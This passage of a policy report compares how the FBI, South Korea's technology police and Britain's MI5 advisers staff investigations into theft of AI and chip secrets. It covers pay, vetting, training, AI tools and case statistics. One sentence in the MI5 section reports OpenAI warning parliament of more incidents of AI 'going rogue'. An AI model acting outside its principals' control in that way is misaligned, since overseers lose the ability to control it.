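A senior FBI specialist would earn roughly half as much as someone doing counterintelligence at an AI company. The FBI generally pays its computer scientists on the federal General Schedule, which has 15 grades. Monster's *Supervisory IT Cybersecurity Specialist (INFOSEC)* (2026), a repost of another agency's job notice, gives the pay range for grade 14 in Arlington, Virginia. The same scale would apply to an FBI employee at that grade in Washington. The table compares this range with the $200,000 to $500,000 that Jason Ma reported for most counterintelligence jobs at AI firms.

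| Point in the range | Grade 14, Washington area | AI company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $143,913 | $200,000 | $56,087 |
| Middle | $165,503 | $350,000 | $184,497 |
| Highest | $187,093 | $500,000 | $312,907 |

At the middle of both salary ranges, choosing the FBI for five years would mean giving up about $920,000, not counting any company shares. The gap would be wider for machine learning researchers, who can earn much more than counterintelligence staff. Federal agencies can normally add a retention payment of up to 25 per cent of salary. At the middle FBI salary, that is up to about $41,000 a year, less than a quarter of the annual pay gap.

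Technical staff also choose jobs for reasons other than pay. Most of the FBI cyber agents whom DOJ OIG interviewed for the 2015 audit said they stayed because of the bureau's mission. The Justice Department's chief AI officer pointed out that government lawyers get experience they could not get elsewhere, whereas ordinary government computer work is much like computer work anywhere. Investigating foreign spies does offer such experience, since a private company cannot search a suspect's house or read intercepted messages. The FBI would probably attract more engineers if it advertised these investigations and kept engineers off routine computer support.

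Vetting is the next obstacle. FBI applicants face interviews, a drug test and a lie detector test. Machine learning researchers often have foreign co-authors, former classmates abroad or a foreign spouse, which gives investigators more to check, and they can accept another job while they wait. The FBI has asked for 72 posts and $18.9 million to meet new federal vetting standards. These include shorter deadlines and are meant to make it easier to accept another agency's investigation or rehire a former employee. DHS has a similar problem with its records. GAO recommended that DHS's new vetting system identify priority posts and track the different ways the department accepts existing clearances.

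The FBI's citizenship rule is a serious obstacle because many leading AI researchers come from China and other countries and have not become American citizens. The FBI can't employ a Canadian professor, but it can ask one to assess unclassified evidence, including most stolen company files, under a confidentiality agreement.

The FBI's age limits apply to agents but not to computer scientists. A new agent must normally be between 23 and 36, and most agents must retire at 57. A researcher who finishes a doctorate at 29 and then spends eight years at an AI company is too old to become an agent. The same person could join as a computer scientist, but agents hold most of the FBI's senior investigative jobs.

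Conflicts of interest are a particular problem because there are so few leading AI companies. A criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. A former OpenAI engineer who still owned OpenAI shares might have to stay out of an investigation into a theft at OpenAI, and perhaps out of one at Anthropic if the case could help or harm OpenAI. Ethics rules also restrict work involving a recent employer, usually for a year. A specialist who hoped to join Anthropic might hesitate to say that a secret stolen from the company was worthless. The two or more specialists on a central FBI team should therefore come from different employers.

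### Ways to get technical people

The table compares six ways to add technical knowledge. The cost figure for a new hire comes from the FBI's budget request, and the times are rough estimates.

| Option | Time to field | Cost | Retention | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train existing agents | Weeks for the basics, two years for a degree | Fees and lost working time | Good, unless the FBI reassigns them | Can search and arrest |
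| Hire specialists as professional staff | Perhaps a year, mostly for vetting | About $1 million each over three years | Weak, because of pay and promotion | Can analyse evidence and testify, but not arrest |
| Second university staff | Several months, or longer without a clearance | Salary, sometimes shared with the university | Two years, or four at most | Cannot arrest |
| Keep a part-time reserve | Days, once vetted | Low, apart from vetting | Good, because members keep their jobs | Cannot arrest |
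| Offer scholarships tied to service | Two to four years | Tuition and living costs | Fixed by the agreement, uncertain afterwards | Can arrest if they become agents |
| Borrow national laboratory staff | Weeks, if they have clearances | Payments to the laboratory | Ends with the loan | Cannot arrest |

**Training agents** is the quickest way to improve every squad a little. A two-week course for 100 agents would take about four years of one agent's working time. At the $616,000 the FBI budgets for a full year of a new field agent, that is roughly $2.5 million before fees. The course could teach agents to recognise when they need a specialist, but it would not make them specialists, just as the longer Quantico course of 2002 did not turn drug investigators into veteran spy hunters. A few agents could study machine learning in more depth, either through a scheme like the one the FBI had in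 2015, which paid for counterintelligence staff to take advanced degrees, or on the Carnegie Mellon model.

Hiring specialists costs the FBI less than hiring agents. A new field agent costs about $1.53 million over the first three budget years, and a new computer scientist about $1.01 million. These sums are well above any federal salary, so they presumably include equipment, training and vetting. In 2015 new computer scientists took a seven-week course at Quantico on applying their skills to investigations. They can't arrest anyone, but that matters little, since in Ding's case the FBI had plenty of agents but needed Google's staff to recognise the code names in his files.

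**Secondments** would bring in people who would never take a permanent government job. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations for up to two years, and extend the loan for up to two more. It does not cover companies, so the FBI could borrow a professor from Stanford but not an engineer from Anthropic. In 2019 Congress authorised a separate exchange between intelligence agencies and private companies, but an engineer who saw a rival's stolen secrets during the exchange would still know them after returning to work.

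Some evidence suggests that technologists will accept short periods of public service. Hysen (2024) told Congress that the United States Digital Service, which he helped to found, had recruited hundreds of them for government "tours of duty". The Trump administration's Tech Force also recruits software engineers and data scientists, and in 2026 it began taking applications from cybersecurity specialists, according to FEDmanager's *Trump Administration Expands Tech Force to Hire Cybersecurity Talent*. Some of these people could work on counterintelligence if the FBI asked for them and could complete their security clearances in time.

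A part-time reserve of outside experts would suit technical problems that the FBI rarely faces. The government can appoint such experts for up to 130 days a year, and in June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including OpenAI's product chief. Twenty reservists working ten days a year each would add only about one full-time person's work, but they would bring a wider range of expertise, since one might know about chip design and another about training data. For each case, the FBI would have to choose a reservist with no stake in the outcome, which would be easier with university staff than with company engineers.

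The CyberCorps scholarship programme already supplies cyber staff by paying for students' cybersecurity degrees in return for government service, and CISA has been recruiting from its 2026 graduates for full-time posts. A machine learning version would take years to produce graduates, and they would have little experience of how leading companies train their models. However, the FBI could vet students while they were still studying, so vetting would not delay their start. Congress would also have to protect jobs for graduates, since a hiring freeze like that of 2013 could leave them with an obligation to serve and no post in which to fulfil it.

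National laboratory staff are the best short-term source of technical expertise. The Energy Department's laboratories employ AI researchers, many of whom have clearances, and scientists there are used to dealing with counterintelligence officers. They may know less than company engineers about the newest commercial methods, but they usually have no financial interest in which company succeeds. To avoid repeating the mistakes of the Kindred Spirit inquiry, the FBI should have these scientists speak directly to the agents on the case.

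The FBI could begin by borrowing two or three laboratory specialists and training the San Francisco agents who deal with AI companies. Permanent specialists could take over once they passed their background checks. Scholarships make sense only if the government expects to need many more of these specialists in the 2030s. That need seems likely, but it is hard to plan for in a field that changes this fast.

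### What a machine learning course should teach

No public FBI document describes a course on investigating the theft of AI research. In 2015 the bureau offered all staff basic online lessons on technology, including one on obtaining and analysing digital records. Its next big training project is an academy in Huntsville, Alabama, where it expects more than 10,000 trainees a year. The 2027 budget request says practical training there will cover drones, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and surveillance, but does not mention machine learning. A 2022 law requires training in emerging technology for the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that, as of September 2024, the FBI could not meet that requirement because it was waiting for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to act. SANS sells a course on machine learning for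 security staff, but it mainly covers using the technology to detect attacks.

A course for investigators should start with what a company produces when it trains a model: code, data, settings, logs and finally the weights. Agents need to know roughly how large these are. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours and should leave an obvious trace. But the settings for the training run might fit in a short text file that an employee could photograph with a phone, and an agent who looked only for huge transfers would miss that theft.

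Training should next cover what to preserve in the first hours, including download records, cloud accounts, messages, and the logs of which jobs ran on which chips. Companies may delete some of these automatically. Agents should also learn to work out with the company the order in which it will shut off a suspect's access, so that the suspect can't delete files first, as Ding did.

Trainees should then practise judging how valuable information is. They could compare two programs for training AI models that use the same free software, only one of which contains a real secret, and work out what to ask an expert, such as whether anyone has published the method, how many people had access to it, and how much time and computing power it would save a competitor. The diagrams from Xiaoxing Xi's case would make a good exercise. Trainees should also write a short explanation of the evidence for a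 judge and have an engineer mark the mistakes.

The course should cover distillation too, including when it might be a crime and when agents could only warn the company.

Classroom teaching would be better than another set of online lessons. In 2013 the FBI surveyed about 1,400 employees with cyber duties, and more than 80 per cent of the 1,154 who answered preferred classroom courses. Inviting security staff from AI companies to some sessions would also help. Companies told the Justice Department's inspector general, for a 2015 audit, that sharing information with the FBI was like sending it into a "black hole". They might share more with agents they had met.

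### What AI tools can do for investigators

The FBI is using more AI, which can do some of the work of linguists, analysts and programmers. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department's 2025 inventory listed 315 uses of AI, 188 of them active, up 31 per cent from 2024. The FBI's number of uses doubled. The public inventory leaves out some sensitive uses, and it doesn't measure how much time AI saves or how often it is wrong.

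In the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, the FBI director says that AI sorts public tips and that it helped the bureau stop a school massacre in North Carolina. The FBI received more than two million calls and electronic tips in the 2025 fiscal year, so some kind of automatic sorting is useful. It could also help a counterintelligence squad notice that employees at three AI companies had reported the same recruiter. But the school case is Patel's own account, and it doesn't show how many important tips the system ranks too low.

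The FBI also uses AI to search large amounts of data and to translate text, audio and video. Patel says the translations are 80 per cent accurate and let linguists concentrate on what matters. That is a sensible role for them. Investigators can use a translation of that accuracy to decide which document to read first, but relying on it unchecked would repeat the FBI's mistake in the case against Anming Hu.

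In an AI theft investigation, AI models may be most useful for reading technical evidence. Current models can explain what a piece of code does, compare it with published code and summarise thousands of log entries. At two minutes a page, a specialist would need almost 12 working weeks to read the 14,000 pages that Ding uploaded. If a tool correctly picked out the most important tenth, the specialist could read those pages in a little over a week, but would still have to check a sample of the rest, because the tool could miss an unfamiliar code name and leave out the most valuable file.

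The FBI has to be careful about where it runs these tools, because an AI company whose secrets were stolen would not want agents to paste them into a competitor's model. The bureau could run a model on its own secure computers, but much of its equipment, especially on classified networks, is so old that it no longer gets security updates. It asked for $2.9 million in 2027 for seven contractors to help it adopt AI securely. Each new use also needs approval from an internal ethics council, and DOJ OIG warned in 2024 that changing rules could create a backlog there.

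Even a very good tool would not replace staff. It can't win the trust of a frightened engineer or follow a suspect to a meeting, and an agent has to swear to the facts in a warrant application. An agent who knows nothing about machine learning also can't tell when the tool's confident-sounding explanation of the code is wrong. A tool would therefore help most in an office with at least one specialist to check its output, and it could do real damage if an office bought it instead of hiring a specialist.

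## Specialist investigators and advisers in South Korea and Britain

The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have tried to bring engineers into agencies staffed mainly by investigators. South Korea instead gave police powers to its patent authority, which already employed engineers and scientists. Britain keeps advice and investigation separate. One part of MI5, the domestic security service, advises companies and universities, a team in the science ministry advises academics, and other officers pursue spies. As far as the public record shows, neither country has yet investigated the theft of an AI model, so the evidence comes mostly from the chip and battery industries.

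### South Korea's technology police

South Korea's patent office, the Ministry of Intellectual Property (the Korean Intellectual Property Office until 2025), employs "technology police". These civil servants can investigate crimes in their own field and arrest suspects before passing the case to prosecutors. They gained authority over patents and trade secrets in 2019 and a dedicated unit in 2021, according to Lee (2026) in *S. Korea moves to block leaks of semiconductors*.

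At first, South Korea's specialist investigators could not investigate someone who was only planning or preparing a leak. A 2024 change in the law removed that limit and added unlawful possession of secrets, the Korean newspaper Asiae reported. The change would matter in a case like Linwei Ding's, because prosecutors had no evidence that he sent Google's files to anybody.

The unit had only 27 officers, and cases were taking a long time, when President Lee Jae Myung told the ministry to expand it in December 2025. It grew to 61 at the end of June 2026. The whole reorganisation added 28 posts, so some of the 34 additional officers must already have worked for the government. A new division of 21 investigators now handles only leaks and thefts of trade secrets and advanced technology. Previously, one division handled trade secrets, patents and copied designs, so time its officers spent on copied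 designs was not available for chip cases. In February 2026, for example, they made an arrest over imitation eyewear after analysing more than 23,000 pages of records, according to Financial News' *Amid Stronger Crackdowns on Technology Leaks and Counterfeits* (2026).

The ministry wants to staff investigations with former patent examiners, people with doctorates, lawyers and patent attorneys. Its head, Kim Yong-seon, said that leak cases are practically impossible to investigate without understanding fields such as semiconductors and AI, as Yang (2026) reported in *김용선 지식재산처장 “전문 수사로 기술유출 '골든타임' 반드시 지켜낼 것”*. Examiners' experience is particularly useful because they routinely compare applications with published work to decide whether an idea is new, which is close to asking whether a trade secret is really secret. An examiner reading Xiaoxing Xi's emails would probably have started by checking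 what Xi had already published.

This skill may be less useful for AI. Companies tend to keep their best training methods out of patent applications, so an examiner may never have seen anything like the stolen material. The ministry says it will strengthen its expertise in electrical engineering, chemistry and mechanical engineering, and the successes it cites involve batteries, chips and product designs.

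Less is public about training. The ministry plans to hold joint courses and exchange staff with the national police, and to improve its investigation manuals. Its problem is the opposite of the FBI's, because its examiners understand the stolen files but still have to learn how to question suspects and seize evidence lawfully. A new committee of outside experts will advise on the most intrusive investigations, and officers will have to record more of their work on video. These precautions are sensible, given the FBI's mistakes when it questioned Ding.

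### From an intelligence tip to charges

A case from October 2026 involved probe cards, which press tiny needles against the contacts on a chip to test whether it works. Three employees of a Korean probe card maker left for a Chinese company. Prosecutors say the three used their former employer's technical data, which the government had designated as advanced technology, to develop products there.

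South Korea's intelligence service provided the lead, according to Yoon (2026) in *반도체 검사 부품 첨단기술 중국서 무단 사용*. The technology police then identified the three suspects, detained one and sent the case to prosecutors in Daejeon, where the ministry is based. The prosecutors investigated further and added a charge under the law that protects industrial technology. After a change in criminal procedure, they asked the technology police to analyze the technical material further before filing charges. Edaily's *반도체 검사 핵심기술, 해외 빼돌린 임직원들 검거* (2026) describes this as the first case in which the technology police detained someone over an overseas leak and South Korea's new Public Prosecution Office brought the charges.

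People who understood the technology therefore worked on the case from the first lead to the indictment, whereas in Ding's case the government's independent expert joined only for the trial.

The case was less successful as prevention, because prosecutors said the Chinese company had already used the data. The extra charge also shows a gap in the technology police's powers. They can investigate the theft of trade secrets, but they cannot yet directly investigate offences involving "national core technologies", which are those the government has listed as most harmful to lose. The ministry is asking for that power.

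### Who else investigates

The national police handle far more cases. In January 2026 they reported 179 technology leak cases and 378 suspects, according to Financial News' *Police Crack Down on Technology Leaks Threatening National Security* (2026). They also take technical advice from the patent authority, according to another Financial News report. The authority's specialists therefore contribute to cases that its own totals don't include.

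The National Intelligence Service looks for technology leaks abroad. It detected more than 100 in five years, nearly four in ten of them involving semiconductors, according to The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Kim (2026) reported in *국정원에 반도체 유출 알린 한국 기술자* that an engineer who told the service about a suspected chip leak has spent almost three years in Chinese detention on suspicion of espionage, and that the service tried and failed to negotiate his release. South Korea began offering rewards for tips about industrial espionage in 2026, but money is unlikely to persuade many Korean engineers in China to risk detention.

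The number of investigating bodies in South Korea is growing. On 19 October the government decided to give the industry ministry its own police to investigate technology leaks, according to Ahn (2026) in *칼 빼든 정부, 산업부에 특사경 도입*. Four months earlier, the Ministry of Intellectual Property had said it wanted to investigate leaks of national core technologies itself. Unless the two ministries agree on who takes which cases, they will compete for the same few specialists.

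Small companies at least have one place to report a theft. In January 2026 six agencies, including the patent authority, the police and the intelligence service, formed a joint task force on technology theft from small firms, KoreaTechDesk reported. In March the government announced a shared reporting centre, called Shinmungo in Korean (Kangxin, *Pan-government Reporting Platform Opens as a “One-stop Response to Technology Theft”*, 2026).

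### What the Korean figures show

The ministry reported that its officers sent 161 technology crime suspects to prosecutors in the first half of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, but the published breakdown gives a different impression. The suspects left after subtracting those in design and patent cases should include those in trade secret cases.

| Suspects sent to prosecutors | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
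|---|---|---|
| Copied designs | 27 | 64 |
| Patents and utility models | 38 | 44 |
| Remainder, including trade secrets | 56 | 53 |
| All technology crime | 121 | 161 |

Copied designs account for almost all of the increase, and the rest fell slightly. These figures can't be used to judge the larger force, which started work only at the end of June.

The ministry also said that the number of suspects in new leak and theft cases had risen by 180 per cent, from 15 to 42. But the average case had 3.5 suspects, up from 1.7, which implies that the number of new cases rose by only about a third, from about nine a year earlier to about 12. At that rate the new division would receive roughly 24 cases a year, or about one for each investigator. That should give its officers time to understand the technology, provided the ministry doesn't move them to other work.

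Lee repeats the ministry's statement that the technology police have prevented more than 10 trillion won ($6.5 billion) in damage. This figure deserves less weight than the case counts because it depends on guessing what a foreign competitor would have done with each secret.

### Sentences and the new espionage law

Many South Koreans think the courts are too lenient. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, looked at 33 cases that trial courts decided in 2021 under the industrial technology law. Judges acquitted in 20 of them and suspended the sentence in nine. Chip engineers want much harsher punishment, according to Park (2026). Park's column, *로펌 대표까지 반도체 기술유출 의혹이라니*, is about a prominent lawyer who denies investigators' suspicions that he helped leak technology from a Samsung subsidiary.

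Harsher penalties would not have changed the 20 acquittals, however. If those cases failed because investigators could not show that the material was secret or valuable, better technical evidence would help more than longer sentences.

Some recent punishments have been severe. In April 2026 a court sentenced a former Samsung researcher to seven years in prison, compared with a day less than a year for Ding. The researcher had helped take Samsung's process for making memory chips to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won developing the process.

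The CXMT case also raises the question on which Ding's espionage convictions failed. Until September 2026, South Korea's espionage law covered only spying for an enemy state, in practice North Korea. A new offence now covers spying for other foreign states and carries at least three years in prison, but it protects "state secrets" and requires a link to a foreign state or a similar body. Park (2026) points out in *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로* that the offence mentions neither national core technologies nor foreign companies. Prosecutors therefore could not assume that it covers a theft like the one from Samsung.

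Ko Dong-jin, an opposition lawmaker who once ran Samsung Electronics, has proposed adding both and raising the minimum sentence to ten years. Under his bill, prosecutors would not have to look for a state link that may not exist. But ten years is a very harsh minimum for someone who takes a few files to a new job. Park supports reform but wants the law drafted carefully so that it does not discourage ordinary job changes abroad or joint research.

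### Britain's advisers

In March 2023 the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, replaced a centre that focused on essential services such as power and transport. The NPSA advises a wider range of organisations on protecting buildings, checking staff and deciding which assets matter most. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computer networks. techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, a summary for technology companies, shows that MI5 refers organisations to both bodies.

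In their joint guidance for technology start-ups, Secure Innovation, the two bodies advise founders to work out what a competitor or foreign state would most want, put a senior person in charge of protecting it, and check investors and suppliers. The NPSA also runs a campaign about fake recruiters on professional networking sites, which could help AI companies. However, Secure Innovation covers emerging technology in general and would not help an investigator assess a stolen training log.

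The British government set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A professor who wants to train a model with a Chinese university might not know that the partner laboratory also works for the army, or that part of the project needs an export licence. The team can explain the risks, usually through the university's research office, and suggest ways to reduce them, but it does not investigate the professor. American academics who watched the prosecutions of Anming Hu and Gang Chen might find it easier to talk to such a team than to the FBI.

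MI5 says in *About Us* that it has more than 5,000 people, but it does not publish how many work at the NPSA. MI5 can get technical help through its partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It describes the partnership's aim as applying AI research to national security problems, which is different from protecting AI research. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, employs people with the skills to judge a stolen file's value. Investigating theft is not part of its main job, but a formal arrangement to lend a few researchers to MI5 would require few resources.

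### MI5's growing work on foreign states

In October 2025 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats had risen by 35 per cent in a year, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. A year later he described a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states, Khanna (2026) reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*. Growth of 35 per cent a year would take more than four and a half years to produce a fourfold increase, so the two figures probably cover very different periods.

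MI5 now puts more resources into state threats than it did during the Cold War, and its chief, Ken McCallum, called this work comparable to its work on terrorism, according to The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026). If that means the two are about the same size, at most around 2,500 people work on state threats, including support staff. That would still be a large commitment for a country of Britain's size.

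But much of the growth seems to have little to do with technology. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and said Russia and Iran use criminals to do their work in Britain. Operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests. Officers trying to stop an arson attack have no time to investigate other cases, such as an engineer copying a folder at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

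McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. His main worry about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might use it to make biological weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) welcomes the centre as a response to extremists who use AI for propaganda. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports its opening alongside OpenAI's warning to members of parliament that there could be more incidents of AI going rogue. The published accounts do not describe the centre as a service for AI companies worried about espionage. But it will presumably need people who understand how models work, and they could also advise MI5 on thefts if asked.

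### Criticism in Parliament

In July 2023 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called the resources devoted to the threat from China "completely inadequate". MI5 has since moved a lot of effort to state threats, but it doesn't publish a breakdown by country, so outsiders can't tell whether it has addressed the committee's complaint.

More criticism followed in September 2025, when prosecutors dropped charges against Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, accused of passing information to China. Both men denied it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that pressure on the authorities to explain the collapse increased when McCallum soon afterwards called Chinese state actors a daily threat to national security. The director of public prosecutions said the government had not provided the evidence he needed that China was a threat to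 national security at the time of the alleged offences. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed confusion between officials and prosecutors and found no organised attempt to stop the case.

More investigators would not have solved that problem. Prosecutors had charged the men under a 1911 law against helping an "enemy". Parliament replaced that law in 2023 with the National Security Act, which also makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. But prosecutors still have to connect the theft to a foreign power, so a British court could have had the same doubts about Ding as the American court did.

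### Compared with the American arrangement

South Korea has the best arrangement for technical judgement, because its specialists investigate cases themselves. The FBI often depends for it on the company that reported the theft. Britain has people with the right expertise in other parts of government, but no publicly known arrangement for bringing them into a theft investigation.

The United States could adopt the Korean idea without giving its patent office police powers. That office employs thousands of examiners, many of them in computing, who are already federal employees and American citizens. The FBI could ask for a few on loan while it tries to hire permanent specialists. The examiners would still need security clearances and help from someone who had trained large models. Adjusted for population, South Korea's 21 leak investigators would be equivalent to about 140 in the United States.

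Britain's system is the easiest for a professor worried about a foreign partner to use, because asking the advice team does not start a criminal investigation. American professors can ask their university's research security office or the SECURE Center. Advice is not enough for a company that suspects an employee of espionage. In Britain the NPSA can help the company prepare, but the police would have to make any arrest. A small Korean company can use the shared reporting centre, while an American one depends on its local FBI squad having time and understanding the problem.

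South Korea also publishes enough figures to compare the number of investigators with the number of leak cases they receive. The FBI and MI5 do not publish the staff numbers or breakdowns needed for this comparison. The FBI could publish how many technology theft cases it opens each year and how many technical specialists work on them. It could do this without naming a target or revealing where its agents are.
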